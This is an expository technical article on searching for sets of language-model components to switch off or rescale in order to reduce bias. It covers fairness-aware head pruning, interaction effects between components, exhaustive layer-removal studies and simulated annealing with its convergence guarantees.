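# Searching for Sets of Model Components to Edit, and Surrogate Models That Make the Search Affordable

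## Choosing which parts of a trained model to change

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. When a trained network has a fault (for example, a language model may write more hostile text about some groups of people than about others), its developers usually train it further. They can instead leave the weights alone and switch off, or turn down, a few of the network's parts. It is hard to know which parts to choose, because a large language model can have a thousand or more candidates, and the only sure way to learn the effect of removing a particular set is to remove it and run the model. Choosing the set is therefore a search problem in which testing each guess requires running the model.

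The main reasons to edit a trained model instead of retraining it are cost and access to training data. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, point out that data collection and training are so expensive for large language models that developers cannot always repeat them when someone finds a bias. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, skip even fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, because they consider it less practical as models grow. Editing also doesn't require the original training data, which helps anyone who downloads a model whose training set is not public. For example, Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *NeuFair*, a method for small classifiers, work from the finished network and a separate set of validation examples. An edit is also easy to undo. However, the search for what to edit may have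 to run the model many thousands of times, which reduces the saving.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Each sublayer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it:

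$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. After the last sublayer, a final matrix converts it into probabilities for the next token. Sublayers can be deleted because their outputs are added to the stream. Without $f_l$, the next sublayer receives $x_l$, a vector of the right size and roughly the kind it normally gets.

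An attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token's position to another. For each token a head computes a query, a key and a value. How well a token's query matches the keys of the tokens before it determines how much of each of their values the head collects. An output matrix then maps the collected values back into the residual stream. Engineers usually write this last step as one large matrix multiplication over all the heads, but Elhage and colleagues show that it splits exactly into a sum,

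$$\sum_h W_O^h\, r^h ,$$

where $r^h$ is what head $h$ collected and $W_O^h$ is that head's block of the output matrix. Removing a head means dropping one term.

The feed-forward sublayer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike transformers, the networks in the NeuFair experiments have no attention or residual stream, only two or three hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons each, but an editor can switch off their neurons in the same way. From here on, a component is any part that an editor can switch off or alter as a unit: an attention head, a neuron, a sublayer or a whole layer.

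Three ways of editing a component are common. Zeroing replaces its output with 0. Averaging replaces the output with its mean over some reference text, so the component no longer responds to the input but still contributes its usual constant amount. Rescaling multiplies the output by a factor $c$, where $c=0$ is the same as zeroing, $c=1$ changes nothing and $c>1$ amplifies. Zeroing and averaging are both forms of ablation, which means switching a component off. Zeroing is the simplest edit, and both head-removal studies above use it. However, later layers were trained with the component contributing its usual amount, so part of the damage from zeroing may come from the missing constant, and that part is little evidence of what information the component carried. Rescaling gives finer control, but the search must then also determine how much to change each component.

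### Heads that share keys and values

In many recent models the head is no longer a fully separate unit. The reason lies in how language models generate text. They produce one token at a time, and to avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens they store them in a key-value cache, which the hardware must load at every step. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, identify this loading as a severe bottleneck. An earlier remedy, multi-query attention, gives all the heads of a layer one common set of keys and values, at some cost in quality and in the stability of training. Grouped-query attention is the compromise that Ainslie and colleagues propose: the heads fall into groups, and each group shares one set. In the notation of *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025),

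$$\text{head}_i = \text{Attention}\big(Q_i,\ K_{g(i)},\ V_{g(i)}\big),$$

where $g(i)$ is the group to which head $i$ belongs. With eight groups, the largest model that Ainslie and colleagues tested needed 0.28 seconds per sample, against 1.51 with ordinary attention, and its average score on summarisation, translation and question answering fell only from 47.2 to 47.1.

Most modern language models use the grouped form, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, name Llama 3 and Qwen3 as examples. They want to make models smaller, which is the same subset problem with a different objective. They remove each key-value head together with every query head that depends on it, so a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads loses four query heads at a time.

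Someone who wants to repair behaviour can instead edit a single query head. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and its own term in the output sum, so one can zero that term and leave the shared keys and values for the rest of the group. This saves little memory, so it is less useful for compression, but it allows a more precise edit. It also makes the list of components to search longer. The two studies of bias in attention heads used models such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, which all have ordinary attention, so their results do not settle whether it is better to edit single heads or whole groups in grouped models.

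### What such an edit cannot do

Switching components off can only produce a network that the original already contained, so it can't add a fact or skill the model never learned. If the components that cause a fault are also needed for other tasks, removing them makes the model less capable. A fault that is spread thinly over the whole network may have no small set of components that causes it. The editor also needs the weights, which rules out models that a company offers only through an online service.

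The search also overfits to some degree. It scores candidate sets on a group of examples, the selection data, and the winning set scores well partly because it happens to suit those examples. A reliable test needs held-out data, which the search never used. For instance, NeuFair's fairness improvements were smaller on held-out data than on the selection data.

### Measuring ability and bias

For language models the usual measure of general ability is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

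$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is a fixed piece of real text and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Dasu and colleagues measure 43.6 for GPT-2 and 6.8 for the much larger Llama-2-7B. Perplexity is easy to compute and needs no human labels, but it is a narrow measure of ability. For example, a model could lose much of its ability to do arithmetic while its perplexity on encyclopaedia text barely changed.

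The bias score in the attention-head studies uses prompts from HolisticBias, a dataset that Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, built by slotting nearly 600 descriptions of people into 26 sentence templates, such as a speaker introducing herself as a Catholic grandmother. The descriptions cover 13 demographic axes, including gender, religion and nationality. Smith and colleagues proposed bias measures of their own, based on how likely a model finds the sentences and on the style of its replies. The score that matters here is a different one, which Zayed and colleagues adapted from earlier work. The model continues each prompt, and a separate classifier rates the continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. In the version of Dasu and colleagues, with $T_g$ for the mean toxicity of subgroup $g$ and $T_G$ for the plain average of these means over all subgroups,

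$$\text{bias} = \sum_{g \in G} \lvert T_G - T_g \rvert .$$

Suppose three subgroups have mean toxicities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. Their average is 0.25, and the gaps from it are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to a score of 0.40. The six unedited models in the *Attention Pruning* experiments have similar gender-bias scores, between 0.399 and 0.446.

This score measures gaps between subgroups, not overall toxicity, so it would drop to zero if an edit pushed all three subgroups up to 0.45, even though the model had become more toxic. Because the score is a sum, it tends to be larger for an axis with more subgroups, which makes comparing gender with age largely uninformative. It also gives each subgroup equal weight, however few prompts the subgroup has. In the gender data, 40% of the prompts belong to the non-binary subgroup and 2.7% to the binary one, so a noisy estimate for a small subgroup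 directly affects the total. Finally, the formula in Zayed and colleagues calculates the gaps for each prompt and then averages them, which can give a different result from using subgroup means. If two subgroups have toxicities of 0.2 and 0.8 on one prompt and 0.8 and 0.2 on the next, the prompt-by-prompt score is 0.6, while the score from subgroup means is 0.

For classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people, NeuFair uses the equalized odds difference (EOD). It compares two groups, for instance men and women, on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of people who merit a "yes" and get one, and the false positive rate is the share of people who merit a "no" and get a "yes" anyway. The EOD is the larger of the two gaps:

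$$\text{EOD} = \max\big(\lvert \text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1\rvert,\ \lvert \text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1\rvert\big)$$

Say a lender's model approves 80 of 100 creditworthy men and 30 of 50 creditworthy women. The true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.20. Among people who would default, it approves 15 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, a gap of 0.05 in false positive rates. The EOD is the larger gap, 0.20, or 20%. As with toxicity, a model can improve its score by treating the better-off group worse. If it approved only 60 of the 100 creditworthy men, the EOD would fall to 0.05.

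### The problem in formal terms

Number the components from 1 to $N$. A mask is a string of bits $s \in \{0,1\}^N$, in which $s_i = 1$ means that component $i$ is removed or edited and $s_i = 0$ means that it stays as it was. The original model is the mask of all zeros. For a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the mask $(0,1,0,0,0,1)$ switches off the second neuron of the first layer and the third neuron of the second. The task is then

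$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^N} \text{cost}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_l \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \le n_u .$$

The budget is the number of components that the search may edit, from a minimum of $n_l$ to a maximum of $n_u$. Both limits matter because removing too few components changes little and removing too many badly damages the model. NeuFair sets the minimum at two neurons and the maximum at roughly 20% to 40% of them, while *Attention Pruning* caps removals at 5% to 20% of the heads, depending on the model.

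The objective has to include general ability as well as bias, because a model that produces meaningless text can get a low bias score when its text is about equally meaningless for every subgroup. When Dasu and colleagues removed random heads from GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, the lowest bias score they found was 0.168, down from 0.399, but that model's perplexity was 54 million, compared with 36 for the original.

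*Attention Pruning* combines the two aims in a weighted sum,

$$\text{cost}(s) = \varepsilon \cdot \text{bias}(s) + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot \text{PPL}(s),$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The weight looks easy to interpret, but its meaning depends entirely on the units. Suppose that an edit lowers bias from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises perplexity from 7 to 8. On the raw numbers, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ rejects this edit by a wide margin, and only a weight above about 0.91 would accept it. The spread of perplexity makes things worse, since random masks on GPT-Neo-125M gave values from 37 to over a trillion. In practice the search therefore works with rescaled quantities: Dasu and colleagues cap perplexity at a maximum and bring both terms into the range from 0 to 1. Where they put the cap affects which masks win, just as $\varepsilon$ does.

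NeuFair instead minimises unfairness and adds a penalty once ability falls below a threshold. Its measure of ability is the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's "yes" decisions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. With $s_0$ for the unedited network,

$$\text{cost}(s) = \text{EOD}_s + p \cdot \text{EOD}_{s_0} \cdot \mathbf{1}\big(\text{F1}_s < t \cdot \text{F1}_{s_0}\big),$$

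where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The standard settings are $t = 0.98$ and $p = 3$. Take an original network with an EOD of 10% and an F1 score of 0.600, which puts the threshold at 0.588. A mask with an EOD of 6% and an F1 score of 0.590 costs 6. A mask with an EOD of 1% and an F1 score of 0.580 costs 1 + 30 = 31, far more than the 10 that it costs to do nothing.

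The main advantage of a threshold is that it makes the acceptable loss clear: "give up at most 2% of the F1 score" is a requirement that people can discuss and check. However, the threshold doesn't reward preserving more ability than it requires, so a mask that loses 1.9% ranks the same as one that loses nothing. A mask that just misses the threshold also gets the same penalty as one that ruins the network. A weighted sum reflects every small change in ability, which gives the search more information, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of ability.

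### How many masks there are

Dasu and colleagues built one network small enough to check every mask. It had two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and they allowed between 4 and 9 removals out of the 32:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{9}\binom{32}{k} = 43{,}076{,}484$$

Testing all of these masks took 60 hours, even though each test takes only milliseconds on a network of this size. The testing was repeated for five trained versions of the network, and in each of them more than 90% of the masks fell below the 98% threshold for the F1 score.

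Checking every mask becomes impractical soon after that. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and therefore $2^{1024}$ masks, a number with 309 digits. Allowing at most 51 removals (5% of the heads) still leaves more than $10^{86}$ masks. If the same number of heads shared keys and values in groups of four, and each group were kept or removed as a unit, there would be 256 groups and $2^{256}$ masks, or about $10^{77}$. Measuring bias and perplexity for a single mask on this model takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

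This would matter much less if each component had a fixed effect. One could then test the 1,024 heads one at a time, which would take a little over nine days on that processor, and remove the worst. Zayed and colleagues score heads this way, but acknowledge that the effect of removing several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects.

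## Why components cannot be judged one at a time

One-shot scoring tests each component alone and then edits the top-ranked ones together. It takes the least computation of any way to choose a mask, with $N+1$ true evaluations for $N$ components, including one for the unedited model. Zayed and colleagues' fairness-aware structured pruning (FASP) applies one-shot scoring to bias and general ability at once.

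### Fairness-aware structured pruning

FASP gives each head $h$ two scores. Both are the value with the head in place minus the value with the head switched off:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \text{bias}_{\text{with } h} - \text{bias}_{\text{without } h}, \qquad z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \text{PPL}_{\text{with } h} - \text{PPL}_{\text{without } h}$$

If removing a head takes bias from 0.40 to 0.35 and perplexity from 30 to 33, its scores are +0.05 and −3. So a positive bias score means that the model is less biased without the head, and a strongly negative perplexity score means that the model needs the head to predict text. FASP then takes two steps:

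1. It protects the fraction $\gamma$ of heads with the lowest $z_{\text{ppl}}$, which are the ones whose removal does the most damage to perplexity.
2. Among the other heads, it removes those with the highest $z_{\text{bias}}$, until it has removed a fraction $\alpha$ of all the heads in the model.

GPT-2 has 144 heads. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, FASP protects 43 of them and removes 14 of the remaining 101.

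The signs of these scores are easy to get wrong. Dasu and colleagues, who compare their own method with FASP, define the scores as FASP does but sort the heads from highest to lowest $z_{\text{ppl}}$ and call the top ones critical. Taken literally, that rule protects the heads whose removal improves the model's text prediction and leaves unprotected the heads whose removal harms it most. This may be only a slip in the description, but the original paper is the safer source for anyone re-implementing FASP.

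Zayed and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.7 and settled on 0.3 for five of their six models and 0.6 for the sixth, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Tuning $\gamma$ involves running the model with whole sets of heads removed, but only the few sets that come from the single-head rankings. When they skipped the protection step and ranked heads by bias alone, bias usually fell further, but perplexity often rose beyond acceptable levels.

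FASP judges heads one at a time and lowered gender bias in all six models, which is an argument that this approach works well enough in practice. The single-head scores clearly carry some information. But these experiments can't show how much better the best mask of the same size would have been, because nobody knows which mask that is.

In an early study of head removal, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part that reads the source sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in half of those cases quality improved. But when they removed heads from the whole model together, quality held up only until about 20% were gone, then dropped sharply. The limit was about 40% for BERT, an older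 language model, which they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the effects of removing single heads simply added, one might have expected to be able to remove most of them with little loss of quality.

This is probably because many heads are superfluous only while the others are present. Measuring each head more exactly doesn't solve this. Removing heads in order of their measured individual effects gave worse results than removing them in order of a quick gradient-based estimate.

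### Interaction in numbers

Let $c(S)$ be the change in the objective when an editor removes the set of components $S$, so that $c(\emptyset) = 0$. The Möbius transform splits this change into one term for every subset of $S$:

$$\mu(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|R|}\, c(R), \qquad c(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} \mu(R)$$

For a single component, $\mu$ is its individual effect. For a pair, it is the joint effect minus the two individual effects, $\mu(\{i,j\}) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$. For three components, it is the joint effect minus all the individual and pairwise terms. The interaction in a set is the sum of $\mu$ over all its subsets of two or more components, and effects are additive exactly when every such term is zero.

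Take three components, A, B and C, and an objective that should stay low:

| Removed | Change in objective $c$ | Möbius term $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 8 | 8 − 1 − 2 = +5 |
| A and C | 5 | 5 − 1 − 4 = 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 − 2 − 4 = −1 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 12 − (1 + 2 + 4) − (5 + 0 − 1) = +1 |

The model performs well if either A or B is removed, but badly if both are. B and C overlap, perhaps because C works on B's output, so removing B already removes part of C's contribution. A and C don't affect each other. With a budget of two removals, one-shot scoring picks A and B because they appear to do the least damage, but removing them together does damage of 8, compared with 5 for either of the other pairs.

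The interaction share is the average gap between the true change and the sum of the individual effects, divided by the average size of the true change. For the three pairs, the gaps are 5, 0 and 1, which average 2, and the average change is 6, so the share is 33%. For the full set, the gap is 5 and the change is 12, so the share is 42%.

### Every subset of layers in four models

Measuring how far one-shot scoring falls short requires the true best mask, and finding it takes exhaustive testing. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for layer removal, where the objective is a faster model that still predicts text well. "Repair" means compensation, a fitted map that makes up for removed layers, but the results here are without it. The researchers mostly treated two neighbouring layers as one component, which left 14 to 20 groups per model. They tested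 every set of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model, and measured the increase in loss on 16 short passages from WikiText-2. This came to about 53,000 masks.

| Model | Groups | Critical groups | Interaction share at 2 removed | Interaction share at the most removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 4 | 21% | 50% (6 removed) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 5 | 15% | 31% (6 removed) |
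| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 3 | 7% | 25% (6 removed) |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 3 | 11% | 22% (4 removed) |

So the individual effects become a worse guide as the budget grows, in all four models. Two quite different patterns are behind these averages.

Su and colleagues call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. A few groups are critical, and they are usually the first in the network. Pairs of critical groups have large negative interaction terms, because the loss saturates once the model has failed. For example, if removing either of two such groups raises the loss by 6, removing both may raise it by 7 instead of 12, which gives an interaction term of −5. The pair is still a bad choice for removal, since an increase of 7 is very large, and all the exact best masks keep every critical group. But simple predictors can wrongly treat the negative term as a benefit.

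Among the remaining groups, by contrast, removing two that are close together does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. This extra harm decays with distance, falling to a little over a third of its size over 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, and it is close to zero beyond about ten layers. When three groups are removed, pairwise terms account for 52% to 76% of the departure from additivity. When more groups are removed, terms for three or more nearby groups become more important.

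One-shot scoring correctly avoids the critical groups, because removing any one of them does so much damage. But the groups that do the least damage individually tend to be neighbours, so it removes an almost unbroken stretch of layers and incurs the extra damage of removing neighbours together for nearly every pair. At four removed groups, its perplexity was 33% above the true optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma-3-4B. From four removals on, the best mask in every model spreads the removals over two or three separate stretches. A protected set like FASP's wouldn't fix this, because the failure doesn't involve critical components. Greedy search, which re-tests the remaining components after every removal, does much better. Compensation changes which masks are best.

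The interaction between nearby layers is still mostly unexplained. It remained when Su and colleagues replaced the removed groups with their average output instead of zeros, so it doesn't arise just because zeroing removes a constant that later layers rely on. The shape of the loss function isn't the main cause either, because the joint changes to the model's raw output scores already differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50% to 70%. The only explanation with some support is that neighbouring layers do similar things. Similarity between layers helped to predict the interaction terms on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, but only weakly on Qwen3-14B and not at all on Gemma.

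### From layers to heads, and from loss to bias

These numbers don't carry over directly to attention heads, because a head is a much smaller part of a model than a group of two layers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the interaction between a head and the rest of the model depends on the change in the head's output, multiplied by the change in everything that bypasses the head and by how strongly the later computation curves. If something similar holds between two heads, small edits should interact weakly.

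But an editor removes many more heads than layers. A mask with 51 heads, the 5% limit for Llama-2-7B, contains 1,275 pairs. If every head has the same individual effect, pairwise terms that average 4% of that effect in size would add up to as much as all the individual effects combined, provided they have the same sign. If their signs are mixed, they mostly cancel. So whether interactions matter for heads depends more on whether they mostly have the same sign than on their typical size, and we can't tell from the layer results whether they do. The layer results are also little guide to how interactions between heads vary with distance, because heads in the same layer work in parallel, while layers work in sequence.

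Changing the objective matters at least as much. Loss saturates once a model fails, but a bias score can go up or down, and it also creates interactions of its own. Dasu and colleagues criticize FASP on the grounds that two heads may each lower bias when removed alone yet fail to lower it when removed together. This can happen even if the heads' effects on toxicity add up perfectly. Suppose that two subgroups have mean toxicities of 0.20 and 0.40, which gives a bias score of 0.20, and that removing either head A or head B lowers the second subgroup's toxicity by 0.20. Either removal alone brings the bias score to 0. Removing both lowers the second subgroup's toxicity to 0, which reverses the gap and returns the bias score to 0.20. The interaction term is +0.40, twice the size of each individual effect, and it comes entirely from the absolute values in the formula.

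### Measured interactions between heads

The most direct measurements come from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", which should continue with "Anna". Their objective is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. They ablated a head by replacing its output with the one it produces on a similar prompt in which no name appears twice.

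Earlier work had identified 26 of the 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating those 26 lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 26 also had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads are useful while the circuit is working, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is the difference between these two effects (−1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52), which is larger in magnitude than the effect of ablating the 118 heads alone.

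An individual head's effect can change sign in the same way. The three name mover heads copy the right name to the output. While they are intact, head 2 in layer 11 hurts the task by 0.36, so one-shot scoring would remove it. Once they are removed, it helps by 0.24. Head 2 in layer 10 has almost no effect at first (0.05) but contributes 0.31 without the name movers. Overlap is also common. All 36 pairs that link one group of heads to the heads supplying it with information have negative interaction terms, from −0.004 to −0.503.

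However, three other heads that earlier work had labelled as backups for the name movers had almost no interaction with them (at most 0.02). These results also all come from one narrow task in a small, old model, which researchers study partly because its backup heads are so well known.

There is some evidence that backup is more widespread. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer took over part of its role. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for many single heads in the later layers. When one is ablated, the parts of the model after it make up for some, but not all, of the loss. Testing such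 heads one at a time underestimates what the model would lose if their backups were ablated too.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each neuron and attention head in GPT-2 contributes to gender bias, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she" after prompts such as "The nurse said that". Much of the effect came from relatively few components, which favors one-shot scoring. But while some components worked more or less independently, others amplified each other's effects.

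Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested a gender-bias task. They scored each head twice, once by inserting its output from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and once by doing the reverse, and ranked the heads by each score. If a head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, the two rankings would be identical, with a rank correlation of 1. The correlation was only 0.603 for gender bias, compared with 0.996 for a task on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. So a head's score for bias depends a good deal on what the rest of the model is computing.

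In larger models, the evidence is mixed on whether interactions between heads matter for choosing heads. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions allowed more heads to be removed than a purely additive model did. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a different task, finding the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for school mathematics problems. An additive method that searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on just 96 heads.

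That comparison gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the evaluations used in its original experiments. Finding five heads that do a lot of damage when removed is also easier than finding fifty that reduce bias and leave everything else unchanged, because a few large individual effects are enough to identify the five. Still, the comparison suggests that interactions can exist without changing which heads one should pick.

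Measuring all the interactions instead of guessing at them would take too long. Llama-2-7B has 523,776 pairs of heads, and at 13 minutes per mask, testing each pair once, without testing any sets of three, would take one graphics processor about 13 years.

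## Simulated annealing over component masks

Simulated annealing avoids the computation needed to measure interactions separately. It tests whole masks, so each result includes the effects of any interactions within the mask, and it uses that result to decide where to search next. The method dates from the 1980s and is modeled on how a solid settles into a low-energy arrangement as it cools slowly, with the objective taking the place of energy. Dasu and colleagues first applied it to component masks in NeuFair, which searches for neurons to switch off in small classifiers.

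### The algorithm

1. Draw a random mask $s$ with between $n_l$ and $n_u$ removals, and evaluate its cost.
2. Pick a component at random and flip its bit, which removes the component if it was present and restores it if it was absent. If the flip would break one of the limits, pick again.
3. Evaluate the new mask $s'$ and compute $\Delta E = \text{cost}(s') - \text{cost}(s)$.
4. If $\Delta E \le 0$, move to $s'$. Otherwise move to $s'$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$, where $T$ is the current temperature, and stay at $s$ if the draw fails.
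5. If the current mask is the best so far, record it.
6. Lower $T$ and go back to step 2. When time runs out, return the recorded mask.

The search sometimes accepts a worse mask because a search that accepts only improvements stops at the first mask that no single flip improves. Suppose that removing component A alone raises the objective being minimized by 0.03, removing B alone raises it by 0.04, and removing both lowers it by 0.05. Starting from a mask that removes neither, a search that accepts only improvements never finds the pair. The limit of $n_u$ removals can cause the same problem even when effects simply add. At the limit, the search must restore a component before it can exchange a good removal for a better one, and restoring that component makes the objective worse.

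Single flips can connect any two allowed masks as long as $n_l < n_u$. If $n_l = n_u$, the number of removals is fixed and every single flip breaks a limit, so the search needs a different move, such as removing one component and restoring another at the same time.

Implementing step 5 of NeuFair's pseudocode as printed can cause the search to lose its best mask. The step stores the latest proposal whenever the current cost is no higher than the recorded one. If the current mask is the best so far and the search rejects a worse proposal, that proposal still overwrites the record. The error is probably in the write-up and not in the software.

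### Setting the temperature

NeuFair lowers the temperature logarithmically, and Dasu and colleagues kept the same schedule for attention heads in *Attention Pruning*:

$$T_i = \frac{T_0}{\log(2+i)}$$

Here $i$ is the number of steps so far and the logarithm is natural. Putting this into the acceptance probability gives a simple power law:

$$e^{-\Delta E/T_i} = (2+i)^{-\Delta E/T_0}$$

With $T_0 = 0.05$, a move that worsens the objective by 0.02 has a 76% chance of acceptance at step 0, 16% at step 100, 2.5% at step 10,000 and 0.4% at step 1,000,000. The cooling is very slow, and the temperature falls by only a third between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000.

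NeuFair's penalty for losing too much ability works through the same formula. For a network with an original equalized odds difference (EOD) of 10%, falling below the F1 threshold adds 0.30 to the cost. At $T_0 = 0.05$, the search accepts such a step 1.6% of the time at the start and practically never after a hundred steps. The penalty cancels out when both the current and proposed masks are below the threshold, so a search that starts among unacceptable masks can move freely between them until it happens to reach an acceptable one. After that, it rarely goes back.

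The starting temperature matters a lot. If it is too low, the search gets stuck in the first local minimum. If it is too high, the search wastes its early steps and, with a fixed time limit, has too few left at low temperatures. A quick estimate, from *Simulated Annealing for Quadratic and Higher-Order Unconstrained Integer Optimization* (2025), is

$$T_0 = -\frac{\Delta E_{\max}}{\ln a},$$

which is the temperature at which the largest relevant rise in cost has probability $a$ of acceptance.

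NeuFair uses a more careful procedure by Walid Ben-Ameur, which finds the temperature that gives a target acceptance rate, 75% in NeuFair's case. It samples cost-raising moves from random masks, estimates the average probability of accepting them at a trial temperature, and adjusts the temperature until the average meets the target. In a simplified example with three sampled moves that raise the cost by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, the average is 60% at a temperature of 0.05 and 76% at 0.10, so the procedure would settle just under 0.10.

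If the sample also contains one move that crosses the F1 threshold and raises the objective by 0.30, the temperature that gives an average acceptance probability of 75% increases to about 0.26. After 10,000 steps, the search would still accept an increase of 0.02 about half the time, compared with about 15% without the extra move. The size of the penalty can therefore affect which moves the search accepts even among masks far from the threshold.

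### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Bruce Hajek proved how slowly annealing must cool to find the best possible solution. For a schedule $T(t) = c/\log(1+t)$, the probability that the search is at a global minimum approaches 1 if and only if $c \ge d^*$. The constant $d^*$ is the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't a global one, where depth is the smallest rise in cost needed to get from there to a global minimum. In the example with components A and B, the depth is 0.03, because the route with the smallest rise removes A first.

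The power law explains why the logarithm appears. At step $t$, the chance of climbing out of the deepest trap is roughly $t^{-d^*/c}$. If $d^*/c \le 1$, the sum of these chances over all steps is infinite, so the search always escapes eventually. If $c < d^*$, or the temperature falls faster than logarithmically, the sum is finite and the search may stay trapped forever.

This guarantee concerns the limit of infinite time, and nobody knows $d^*$ for a real network without exploring its masks. Mitra, Romeo and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (1986), in *Convergence and finite-time behavior of simulated annealing*, also bounded how far the search can be from the optimum after a finite number of steps. From their results, Dasu and colleagues derive a bound for NeuFair. If

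$$T_0 \ge (1 + p \cdot \text{EOD}_{s_0})(n_u - n_l),$$

then the probability of finding a global minimum within $k$ steps is more than

$$1 - A\left(\frac{k}{n_u-n_l}\right)^{-c}, \qquad c = \min\left(\frac{1}{(n_u-n_l)\,N^{\lceil (n_u-n_l)/2 \rceil}},\ \frac{4}{T_0 S^2}\right).$$

Here $A$ is a constant, $S$ is the number of examples in the selection data, and $c$ is unrelated to the $c$ in Hajek's schedule.

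This bound has little practical value for one of NeuFair's own networks. The classifier for the Bank dataset has 64 hidden neurons, limits of 2 and 24 removals, and an original EOD of 13.8% on the selection data, so the condition requires a $T_0$ of at least 31. Even after a million steps, a search started at that temperature would accept 83% of the moves that incur the full penalty, so it would hardly differ from a random walk. The exponent $c$ is about $6 \times 10^{-22}$. Halving the bound on the probability of failure would require multiplying the number of steps by $2^{1/c}$, a number with nearly $5 \times 10^{20}$ digits. The network has fewer than $2 \times 10^{19}$ masks, so testing all of them would be far faster.

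This is a general problem with such bounds. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, point out that the guarantees for annealing don't establish that it beats exhaustive search. For very long runs, a random walk, which accepts every move, has a better guarantee than annealing. The bound on its probability of never visiting an optimum shrinks exponentially with time, while the bound for annealing shrinks only as a power of time. They conclude that such analyses are largely irrelevant to practice, and they find no convincing theoretical reason to lower the temperature instead of holding it constant.

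*Probabilistic Guarantees for Practical LIA Loop Invariant Automation* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which uses annealing to help prove that computer programs are correct, likewise reports that the temperature the theory recommends doesn't always give the best results. It uses Ben-Ameur's procedure instead, as NeuFair does. This is sensible, but the convergence bound then no longer applies to the search that actually runs.

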